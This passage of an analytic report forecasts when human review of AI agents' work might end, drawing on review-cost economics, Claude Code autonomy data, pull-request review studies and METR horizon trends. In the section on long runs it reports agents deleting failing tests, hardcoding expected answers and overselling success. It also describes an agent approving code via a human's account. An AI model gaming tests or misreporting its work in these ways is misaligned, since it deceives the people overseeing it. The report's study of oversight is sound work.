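Since reviewers miss some failures, the firm needs a stricter limit on the failures they do find. At the threshold, reviewers would find failures in a fraction c/L of results, so the firm needs about 3L/c clean reviews. That is 60 in the $3,000 case and 6,000 in the $300,000 case. At $150 each, they cost about $9,000 and $900,000. The total is always about 3L, so the evidence needed to stop reviewing costs as much as three uncaught failures, however cheap each review is. (The firm gets some of this back, because the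 reviews also prevent losses.)

A firm that handles ten of the high-stakes tasks each working day would need more than two years to complete 6,000 reviews. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends testing again after every change of model or prompt, which could restart the count several times. An agent may therefore pass the threshold long before its users can confirm it.

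When an agent's error rate is uncertain, it is safer to keep reviewing its work. In Lijo's main example, underestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with missed errors, compared with only 7 minutes for overestimating it by the same factor.

### Rare, very large losses

The formula uses the average loss, which a firm may not be able to estimate from its own experience. Consider an agent whose failures usually cost $1,000 but cost $10 million one time in a thousand. The average loss is about $11,000, which gives a threshold of 98 percent for a $150 review with d = 0.7. A firm that had seen 500 failures would have a 61 percent chance of having seen no $10 million failure. In that case, it would estimate the average loss at $1,000 and the threshold at 79 percent.

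The GDPval savings estimates omit catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3 percent of the GPT-5 results that lost to human work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If each of those cost $100,000 and every other failure cost the $361 needed to redo the task, the catastrophic ones would account for nine tenths of the average loss per failure. Including them would raise the success rate needed to justify skipping an $86 review from 66 to 96 percent.

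When one failure could bankrupt a firm or kill someone, the firm needs to limit the chance of that failure directly rather than rely on an average. To keep the chance below 1 percent a year over 10,000 tasks, the risk per task must be below one in a million. Demonstrating that would take about three million reviewed tasks without such a failure. No realistic review record would be that long, so the firm has to limit what the agent can do.

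### Reliability beyond the average success rate

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts, each of which affects the review decision:

| Part of reliability | What it measures | Effect on review |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome | Past results are a better guide to the next run |
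| Robustness | Whether performance survives reworded requests and faulty tools | A measured success rate still holds when conditions change |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | People can review the doubtful results and skip the rest |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | The possible loss is smaller |

They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. They kept safety out of the overall score so that good average behaviour could not hide rare, severe harm.

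Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did, but on the assistant tasks it is not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampled review depends on that separation. If an agent's stated confidence is 90 percent for every answer and 90 percent of its answers are right, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly, but its user still can't tell which results to check.

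These findings don't contradict METR's trend, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. But the findings suggest that longer horizons won't automatically make it easier to choose which results to review. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks.

### Oversight costs in work with many steps

Many business processes need a decision at each step, so a firm can review some steps and automate others. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, model such a process as a Markov chain, in which the chances of each next step depend only on the current state. A rule sends a step to a person if the state is rare in past records, if its usual next step is unclear, or if a lot of money is involved. The expected cost of a case is

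c_A × (number of steps) + (c_H − c_A) × (steps sent to a person) + λ × (errors on automated steps)

where c_A is the cost of an automated step, c_H the cost of a step that a person handles, and λ the cost of an error.

They applied this to a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. Under one version of the rule, 72 percent of steps could run automatically, but only 50 percent of cases could run from start to finish without a person. They then simulated an agent that always chose the most common next step, and tested it on later cases:

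| Rule for sending steps to a person | Human interventions per case | Cases completed without an agent error | Cases completed with no intervention and no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Moving from the strict rule to the medium one saves 0.76 interventions per case but spoils another 6 percent of cases, so it is worthwhile only if one spoiled case is less bad than about 13 interventions. Moving from medium to loose is worthwhile only if one spoiled case is less bad than about eight interventions, so the break-even point depends on which rule is being relaxed, even within one process.

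The simulated agent is much simpler than a language model, and the test counts any departure from what employees actually did as an error, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. However, a firm could use the method to estimate the costs from its own records before using an agent.

### A threshold for each class of task

These invented cases, all with d = 0.7, show how far apart thresholds can be within one company:

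| Task | Review cost | Loss from a missed failure | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an internal meeting | $30 | $100 | 57% |
| Change an internal tool | $100 | $1,000 | 86% |
| Change a customer-facing product | $150 | $3,000 | 93% |
| Change a payments system | $150 | $300,000 | 99.93% |

If METR's logistic curve held at such high success rates, with a horizon ratio of 5 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, then on tasks of the same length agents would reach the first threshold about three and a half years before the last. A forecast should therefore give a separate date for each class of task, and state the review cost, the possible loss and the share of failures that review would catch. If a single failure could be ruinous, or the harm would happen before anyone could review the result, forecasters cannot set a date from a rising success rate alone.

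## How much agent work already goes unreviewed?

People already use a large minority of agents' code without any recorded human review. At one software company, the share of code changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent by April 2026, when AI was writing about nine in ten changes. In public open-source projects, the share of agents' accepted changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026. The length of tasks agents could complete rose throughout, so it can't alone explain why review became rarer at the company and more common in the open-source projects.

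### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other companies' software that calls Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the study measures turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts.

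The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. To see the most ambitious uses, Anthropic tracked the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42. Someone who gave Claude 50 instructions every working day would see a turn that long about once a month.

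The decline may have little to do with trust. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. Either change could lower the figure even if users were just as willing to let Claude work alone.

Two other datasets give somewhat higher figures. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code use at companies that share their engineering data with Jellyfish, an analytics firm. It reports a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes up to late April 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 55 minutes at the same percentile for open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions between February and September.

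Idle time explains some of Jellyfish's higher figure. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another checked on something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Jellyfish Research also reports that 83 percent of the longest turns had low supervision, meaning the user was active for at most 30 percent of the time. But a user who typed for 15 minutes during a 94-minute run would still fall in that group, so long runs count as having low supervision almost automatically.

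### Approving and interrupting

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Users can gain experience quickly, since they spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code in a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. Automatic approval would therefore probably spread for a while even if models stopped improving.

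Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop one, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. If interruptions were independent of one another, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 61 percent of ten-turn sessions, and a beginner in 40 percent.

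The developers in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5 percent of Claude Code turns and objected to the result after about 46 percent. SWE-chat found similar rates even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. People must look at a result to object to it, but they can notice a crash without reading the code. The high objection rate fits OpenAI's finding that more than half of its agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved an intervention.

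*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 57 percent watched agents' output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening, which 65 percent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. The same share wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, where the review threshold is likely to be highest.

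Approving an action often involves little checking. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people approve actions without checking them, because most of the actions are probably safe.

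Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. Even so, the drop during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

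Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automated check instead of asking the user, unless the user has chosen another setting. A rise in automatic approval after that date will partly reflect Anthropic's new default, so it will be weaker evidence that users trust Claude more.

People also oversee a smaller share of actions when the work is harder. For other companies' agents, the February study estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true rates are probably lower. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff check the finished work later.

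### Who reads the code before it goes into use

Pull requests provide more direct evidence about review, because the platforms that host code record who commented on each change and who approved it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026:

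| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading and others no reading at all, so the share of changes that nobody really read was somewhere between 32 and 79 percent.

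People at the company reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the number without a human review grew about ninefold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

The simplest explanation for this is that the company had more code than its reviewers could handle. People don't seem to have decided that agents had become reliable. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review. After June 2025, the AI-written ones drew about 9 percent more human comments. If reviewers could check no more than they did in April and the volume doubled again, the reviewed share would fall from 68 to 34 percent, however good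 or bad the agents were.

In public projects, by contrast, human review of agents' work has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 percent, close to the steady rate for pull requests by people. Developers seem to have started treating agents' work like anyone else's.

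For 40 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. A forecast of unreviewed work should count the developer's check as review, because a person looked at the result before it went into use.

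Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found less review. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in a public dataset called AIDev, 61 percent had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing only 16 percent of all the pull requests. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30 percent of the agents' and 31 percent of the people's. The low overall figure may therefore reflect which projects use agents more than how people treat agents' work. The owner of a small project can also read a change and merge it without recording a review.

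Reviews may become lighter with repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in the same AIDev data, over seven months of 2025. From each person's earlier reviews to their later ones, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and the rate of requests for changes halved. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

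Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, but they did not directly measure code quality, and better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. Both findings could be true if reviewers start out stricter with agents and relax as they gain experience.

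Agents are also making approval records less reliable. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studies the London fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the product's main code, excluding routine bot updates, had the required approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27 percent), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

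Even when a person approves a change, they may not have read all of its code. One of the startup's engineers told Manji, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line" (a diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes). That engineer has agents read the code and draft the review, then checks their findings before deciding. Manji also cites a report by Anthropic that it merges over 30,000 changes a day and that its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line. A forecast that counts these checks as review will give a later date for the end of review than one that requires a person to read the code.

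None of these studies measures how long the unreviewed changes would have taken a person. Many were probably small, because the median pull request at He and colleagues' company in April 2026 changed 61 lines. A company can therefore leave a third of its changes unreviewed and still check nearly all the work that would take a person four hours.

### Did permitted runs grow with the horizon?

The table sets the longest runs beside the 50 percent horizon of a leading model at the time, as measured on METR's January suite.

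| Period | 99.9th percentile run | Source | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | under 25 minutes | Anthropic | 3 hours 34 minutes (GPT-5) |
| Early January 2026 | over 45 minutes | Anthropic | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Mid-February 2026 | about 42 minutes | Anthropic | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Up to late April 2026 | 94 minutes | Jellyfish Research | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
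| February to September 2026 | 55 minutes | Baumann and colleagues | about 12 hours at the start (Claude Opus 4.6) |

All five figures are for one product, but they come from three groups of users, and only Anthropic's three are comparable. Between the first two, the longest runs grew at least 1.8-fold and the horizon grew 1.5-fold. By mid-February, the horizon had more than doubled again, but the longest runs had become slightly shorter. If the runs had grown as much as the horizon, they would have reached about 100 minutes.

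That comparison is a little unfair, because Opus 4.6 had been out for at most two weeks and its measured horizon is very uncertain. Even so, it shows no sign of a fixed relationship between the two that a forecaster could extrapolate.

Anthropic points out that run length rose smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced sudden jumps. It suggests that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. Slow adoption weakens this evidence, because it would also smooth out a jump in capability. At He and colleagues' company, developers took up each new model over several months.

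Jellyfish found that the longest turns held steady at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. With its successor, Opus 4.7, they rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish Research thinks users explore what a new model can do until they find a stable way of working with it. If so, Opus 4.7 changed what people tried for a few weeks but had little lasting effect on how long they let the model run.

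Product features can lengthen runs without a new model. Osmani describes modes in Claude Code and Codex that keep an agent working towards a goal until it meets a measurable condition, or that start it on a schedule. Removing approval requests also lengthens runs, because the agent no longer has to stop and wait for an answer, while faster models shorten them.

So far, the time people let agents run has grown more slowly than METR's time horizon, and habits and product changes seem to explain the changes in run length at least as well as capability does. A forecast that run length would grow in proportion to the horizon would have been wrong within two months of January 2026.

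### Do people trust agents too little or too much?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It contrasts the 42-minute run with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the first is the agent's runtime and the second is task length. It also cites its own employees' use of Claude Code between August and December 2025, when interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session and Claude, by its own judgment, succeeded twice as often on their hardest tasks.

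Converting runtime into task length removes most of the gap for the longest runs. If Claude worked five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute run would cover three and a half hours of human work. That is below Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon, but about four times its 80 percent horizon of 49 minutes. Even the smaller discount for real work estimated from OpenAI's data, a factor of 7, would cut the 50 percent horizon to about 46 minutes. At least some of the longest runs probably went well beyond what the model could do reliably.

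Typical turns are far shorter than any of these horizons. Many requests are small, so this isn't strong evidence that users are being cautious. In SWE-chat, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, which a capable agent can finish in seconds.

There is better evidence that people sometimes stop checking too early. At the company He and colleagues studied, a third of changes stopped getting human review as volume outgrew the reviewers, regardless of whether the agents had passed a review threshold. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands and did worse as requests accumulated. In SWE-chat, sessions where the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the committed code rose from under 20 percent of all sessions in February to over 50 percent in recent months. An automated scan found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in code from these sessions,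 compared with 0.12 in code from sessions where people wrote everything.

People can be too cautious and too trusting at the same time. A developer may waste time approving fifty harmless commands one by one, and then be too inattentive to stop a dangerous one. If the agent succeeded more often, these approvals would be even less useful, and the developer would be no more alert.

### Long runs that fail unnoticed

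Some practitioners doubt that long unattended runs are as successful as they look. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, argues that agents often fail without anyone noticing and then build further work on the mistake. He says the problem is usually exposed by mutation testing, which plants faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Agents may also delete failing tests or write the expected answers into the code so that the tests pass. Gorman's examples include a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in long runs, and he says neither worked.

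Gorman gives no failure rate, and two disappointing projects don't support his suggestion that this kind of technology may never produce reliable long runs. The compiler was also built before Cotra revised her forecast in March, and models have improved a great deal since then. But the mechanism he describes is real, since METR found such false successes on its own long tasks. The problem may be rarer in ordinary use. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. However, most of those sessions consisted of short turns, and an analysis of transcripts can miss failures that neither the agent nor the user noticed.

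At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is only modest reassurance, because someone has to discover a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it, and less review makes discovery less likely.

Statistics on run length have the same weakness because they count a 45-minute run the same whether the agent succeeded or left a hidden fault. A user who never finds the fault has reason to allow a longer run next time.

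## How is a date calculated, and how far does it move?

METR's trend in task length, adjusted for real work, suggests that agents will succeed on 95 percent of eight-hour tasks in about August 2028. Plausible changes to the inputs give dates from mid-2027 to early 2030. Extrapolating OpenAI's success rates instead gives July 2028, but relies on only two measurements. Both dates were calculated for this report from published figures and are not forecasts by METR or OpenAI. Most published forecasts fall in the same few years, but they predict what agents will be able to do, not when people will stop reviewing the results.

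### The date formula

The trend gives a date through this formula:

date = now + D × log₂(k × r × t / H)

Here t is the task length, k is the real-work discount, r is the horizon ratio at the required success rate, H is today's 50 percent horizon and D is the doubling time. Multiplying k, r and t gives the 50 percent horizon that agents would need on METR's tasks. Dividing that horizon by H gives the growth still required, and the logarithm converts that growth into doublings.

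For an eight-hour task, skipping review saves money once the agent succeeds about 95 percent of the time, if a review costs $200, an uncaught failure costs $5,700, and reviewers catch 70 percent of failures.

Kinniment and colleagues' naive extrapolation, which continues the current trend, reaches a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Early December 2026 is about two doublings before that, so the trend puts today's horizon at about 50 hours, which is the starting point for the dates below. The best models measured in November had horizons of roughly 40 hours, and starting from 40 instead would make every date about a month later.

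Suppose real work is no harder than METR's tasks, so k is 1. If the 50 percent horizon is 5 times the 80 percent horizon, then under the logistic curve it is about 31 times the 95 percent horizon. Agents would therefore need a 50 percent horizon of 244 hours to succeed on 95 percent of eight-hour tasks. That is 4.9 times today's horizon, or 2.3 doublings, which would take about eight months, until August 2027. With a constant failure rate, the 50 percent horizon is about 14 times the 95 percent horizon, so agents would need a 50 percent horizon of 108 hours, which they would reach in April 2027.

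Suppose k is 10, between the discounts of 7 and 18 calculated from OpenAI's March and October data. An eight-hour job at work is then as hard for an agent as an 80-hour benchmark task. The required horizon rises tenfold, to 2,440 hours, and the date moves later by 3.3 doublings, or almost exactly a year.

The table repeats these four calculations at November's doubling time and at both ends of its 95 percent interval.

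| Assumptions | D = 2.1 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount, constant failure rate | February 2027 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| No discount, logistic curve | April 2027 | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| Tenfold discount, constant failure rate | September 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
| Tenfold discount, logistic curve | November 2027 | August 2028 | March 2029 |

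The doubling time, D, affects the date more in the lower rows because more doublings remain. Varying D across its whole interval moves the date by about three months with no discount and a constant failure rate, and by 16 months with a tenfold discount and the logistic curve.

The best main case uses the tenfold discount and the logistic curve. This is because the discount reflects how agents perform at work, and the logistic curve fits METR's measured ratios better than a constant failure rate does. But this case requires a 50 percent horizon of 2,440 hours, which is more than a working year, and METR may never be able to measure a horizon that long.

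A firm can test the forecast without measuring that horizon by giving agents eight-hour jobs and counting the failures. About 60 successes in a row would be good evidence of a 95 percent success rate.

### Which input moves the date most

This table changes one input at a time and keeps the rest of the main case fixed.

| Input | Main case | Range | Resulting dates | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
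| Required success rate | 95% | 80% to 99% | October 2027 to June 2029 | 19 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months | November 2027 to March 2029 | 16 months |
| Real-work discount | 10 | 4 to 33 | March 2028 to February 2029 | 11 months |
| Today's 50 percent horizon | 50 hours | 115 to 22 hours | March 2028 to December 2028 | 9 months |
| Horizon ratio at 95% | 31 | 14 to 41 | April 2028 to September 2028 | 6 months |

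The required success rate moves the date most, but it varies between jobs because each has its own review threshold. The doubling time is the largest source of real uncertainty, and no firm can reduce that uncertainty by studying its own work.

The date also depends on the task length chosen. Each doubling of the length makes the date one doubling time later, so in the main case agents reach a 95 percent success rate on one-hour tasks in September 2027 and on 40-hour tasks in April 2029.

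The range for today's horizon comes from the 2.3-fold timing error that ErnestScribbler considered. This error matters less than the table suggests, because METR's horizon also goes into the discount. An error in it changes k and H by the same factor and cancels out of the formula, leaving only the horizon at work, which is five hours in the main case.

One problem with the discount is that it seems to grow with the success rate. At 80 percent success, it was about 29 in OpenAI's October data, and Naam puts it at 33. Extending the October curve to 95 percent gives a discount of about 50, which moves the date to April 2029. This is a long extrapolation, because OpenAI's data cover tasks of two to eight hours and the curve reaches 95 percent only on tasks of less than two minutes.

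The discount could also grow over time. If it doubles every 13 months, as the comparison between March and October suggested, the horizon at work doubles only every five months. The date then becomes April 2029, eight months later than with a constant discount.

Errors in the doubling time, the discount and the ratio would rarely all shift the date in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their combined effect is a range of about 20 months, from autumn 2027 to mid-2029. The date is June 2027 if all three inputs take the values that favour early success, and February 2030 if they all take the values that favour late success. Changing only the doubling time, to METR's original seven months, would move the main case to March 2030, but growth has been much faster than that since 2023.

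All of these dates assume steady exponential growth. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the date moves four months earlier, to April 2028. If horizons level off at 400 hours, agents reach the 244 hours needed without a discount but never the 2,440 hours needed with one. Such a ceiling would therefore change the forecast far more than any error in the table.

### Extrapolating OpenAI's success rates

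OpenAI's data on its own researchers can be used to forecast a date without METR's benchmark, a discount or a horizon ratio. The method is to extend a line through the March and October rates that EconoTimes reports.

The line has to run through the log-odds of success, not the success rate, because a rising straight line through the success rate would eventually pass 100 percent. The log-odds is 0 at a success rate of 50 percent, 1.4 at 80 percent and 2.9 at 95 percent. It is also the natural scale if METR's curve is right. On tasks of a fixed length t, that curve gives

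log-odds = β × ln(h / t)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. If h doubles at regular intervals and β doesn't change, the log-odds rises by the same amount every month.

On four- to eight-hour tasks, the log-odds rose from −1.90 (13 percent) to −0.62 (35 percent) in seven months, or by 0.18 a month. On two- to four-hour tasks, it rose by 0.15 a month. Continuing both lines from mid-October gives these dates:

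| Success without intervention | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | August 2027 | September 2027 |
| 90% | February 2028 | January 2028 |
| 95% | July 2028 | May 2028 |
| 99% | June 2029 | February 2029 |

An eight-hour task is at the top of its band, whose midpoint is 5.7 hours. Correcting for the extra length, based on the difference between the two bands in October, moves the forecast later by a little over a month. The forecast success rate on an eight-hour task then reaches 80 percent in October 2027 and 95 percent in July 2028.

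The two methods give very similar success rates for an eight-hour task at work:

| Date | METR's trend, tenfold discount | OpenAI's success rates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 40% | 37% |
| June 2027 | 64% | 64% |
| December 2027 | 83% | 84% |
| June 2028 | 93% | 94% |
| December 2028 | 97% | 98% |

The match in December 2026 is expected, because the tenfold discount came from the same OpenAI data. The match in growth, however, is some evidence that progress on the benchmark carries over to research work at about the same speed. With a horizon ratio of 5, METR's doubling time implies that the log-odds rise by 0.17 a month, and OpenAI's two bands rose by 0.18 and 0.15.

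The forecast can be tested well before 2028. If agents at OpenAI complete fewer than half of their eight-hour tasks without intervention in June 2027, the date for 95 percent success will probably be later than forecast. The test would need a similar mix of tasks and the same scoring method.

### Why two points are a fragile forecast

In the table of OpenAI dates, agents reach a 95 percent success rate on four- to eight-hour tasks two months before they reach it on two- to four-hour tasks. The success rate on the longer tasks started lower but rose faster, so the two trend lines cross in about December 2027. Longer tasks should not become easier than shorter ones, so at least one of the lines must bend before then.

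With only two points, a small error at either end also changes the slope. If the true March rate for the longer tasks was 16 percent instead of 13, the forecast date for reaching 95 percent on them moves from May to October 2028. If it was 10 percent, the date moves to February 2028. Two points can't show whether progress was steady, either. One good model release in the summer could have produced most of the rise.

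Researchers may also have changed what they asked agents to do, as OpenAI cautioned. Suppose six of the 22 percentage points gained came from researchers choosing easier tasks. Agents' success rate on March's mix of tasks would then have been 29 percent in October, and the calculated date for reaching 95 percent on that mix would be January 2029. If researchers instead gave agents harder tasks, the real date would be earlier than the calculated one.

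The mix of work that researchers delegate to agents probably changed. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. Part of that increase may reflect more expensive models, but researchers are unlikely to have expanded their use so quickly while delegating exactly the same kinds of work.

Impossible requests would cause a worse problem, because if they make up one request in twenty, the success rate can never pass 95 percent. Extrapolating a line through the log-odds would miss this limit, because the success rate would follow the expected trend until it came close to 95 percent.

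Separate forecasts for each kind of work would help with both problems. If OpenAI's success rates for monitoring training runs (79 percent) and writing serving code (25 percent) both improve as fast as the rate on four- to eight-hour tasks did, monitoring would reach 95 percent in June 2027 and serving code in July 2028. Both rates are averages over tasks of every length, so these dates are not forecasts for eight-hour tasks. Still, the 13-month gap between two kinds of work at the same company is larger than most of the spreads in the sensitivity table.

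### Published extrapolations of the horizon

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026), a study of whether companies might build software with agents instead of buying it, contains the most detailed published set of horizon dates. It finds a doubling time of 129 days, or 4.2 months, for models released since 2023, and extends that trend to a working week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours). It also extends the slower trend that starts in 2019.

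| Task length and success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week, 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month, 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year, 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

In METR's November measurements, the best models could already do tasks about a working week long, so the trend since 2023 has been much more accurate so far. METR's newer doubling time implies that models will do tasks a working month long at 50 percent success in about June 2027, three months earlier than the trend since 2023 implies.

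Malo and colleagues also tested how well an earlier forecast would have done. They fitted a trend to leading models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025, then compared it with the eight leading models measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. At the 129-day doubling time, that is an error of nearly eight months.

The published interval for when AI agents will reach 50 percent success on tasks a working month long runs from April 2027 to February 2028. It comes from refitting the trend to random resamples of the models, so it leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks and about which years to include. Fitting the trend from 2019 onward gives a date nine months after the interval ends. Such an interval is much too narrow for planning a change in human review.

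Their dates for 80 percent success can also be used to check the main case. With a horizon ratio of 5, a 50 percent horizon of 2,440 hours corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of 488 hours. Interpolation between their dates for a working month and a working year gives 488 hours in April 2029 on the faster trend and June 2031 on the slower one. The April 2029 date is eight months later than the main case's date, mainly because the underlying data end with models from April 2026 and show slower growth than METR measured in November.

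*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses a very different measure, the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On this measure, AI reaches human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

Matching the performance of METR's contractors is a poor standard for unreviewed work, although comparing agents with people sounds closer to how employers decide whose work to check. The contractors had a 50 percent horizon of only about an hour and a half, and an employer wouldn't normally stop reviewing someone who failed half of all 90-minute tasks.

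### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used to rely heavily on time horizons in its forecasts. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's latest forecast relies mostly on other evidence.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Most of their methods extend trends closer to research itself:

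| What they extrapolate | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| How much more work employees say AI lets them do | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| AI's effect on software research as benchmark scores rise | July or December 2027 |

They also kept only the runs of their existing forecasting model that matched current estimates of AI's effect on progress. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027.

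METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the largest single influence on the forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had found less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November, even with their most aggressive model.

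Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The forecast moved this far in three months because of evidence that few people can see, so it could easily move again.

Even if the forecast is right, human review may not end. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Such a company could still do better if people reviewed the AI's work. It might even value reviewers more, since AI that does research faster than people can also make mistakes faster.

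They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work includes reviewing, so machines could then check one another's work better than people could. People might still not let them, and the group argues for pausing or slowing development because companies are not on track to align such systems.

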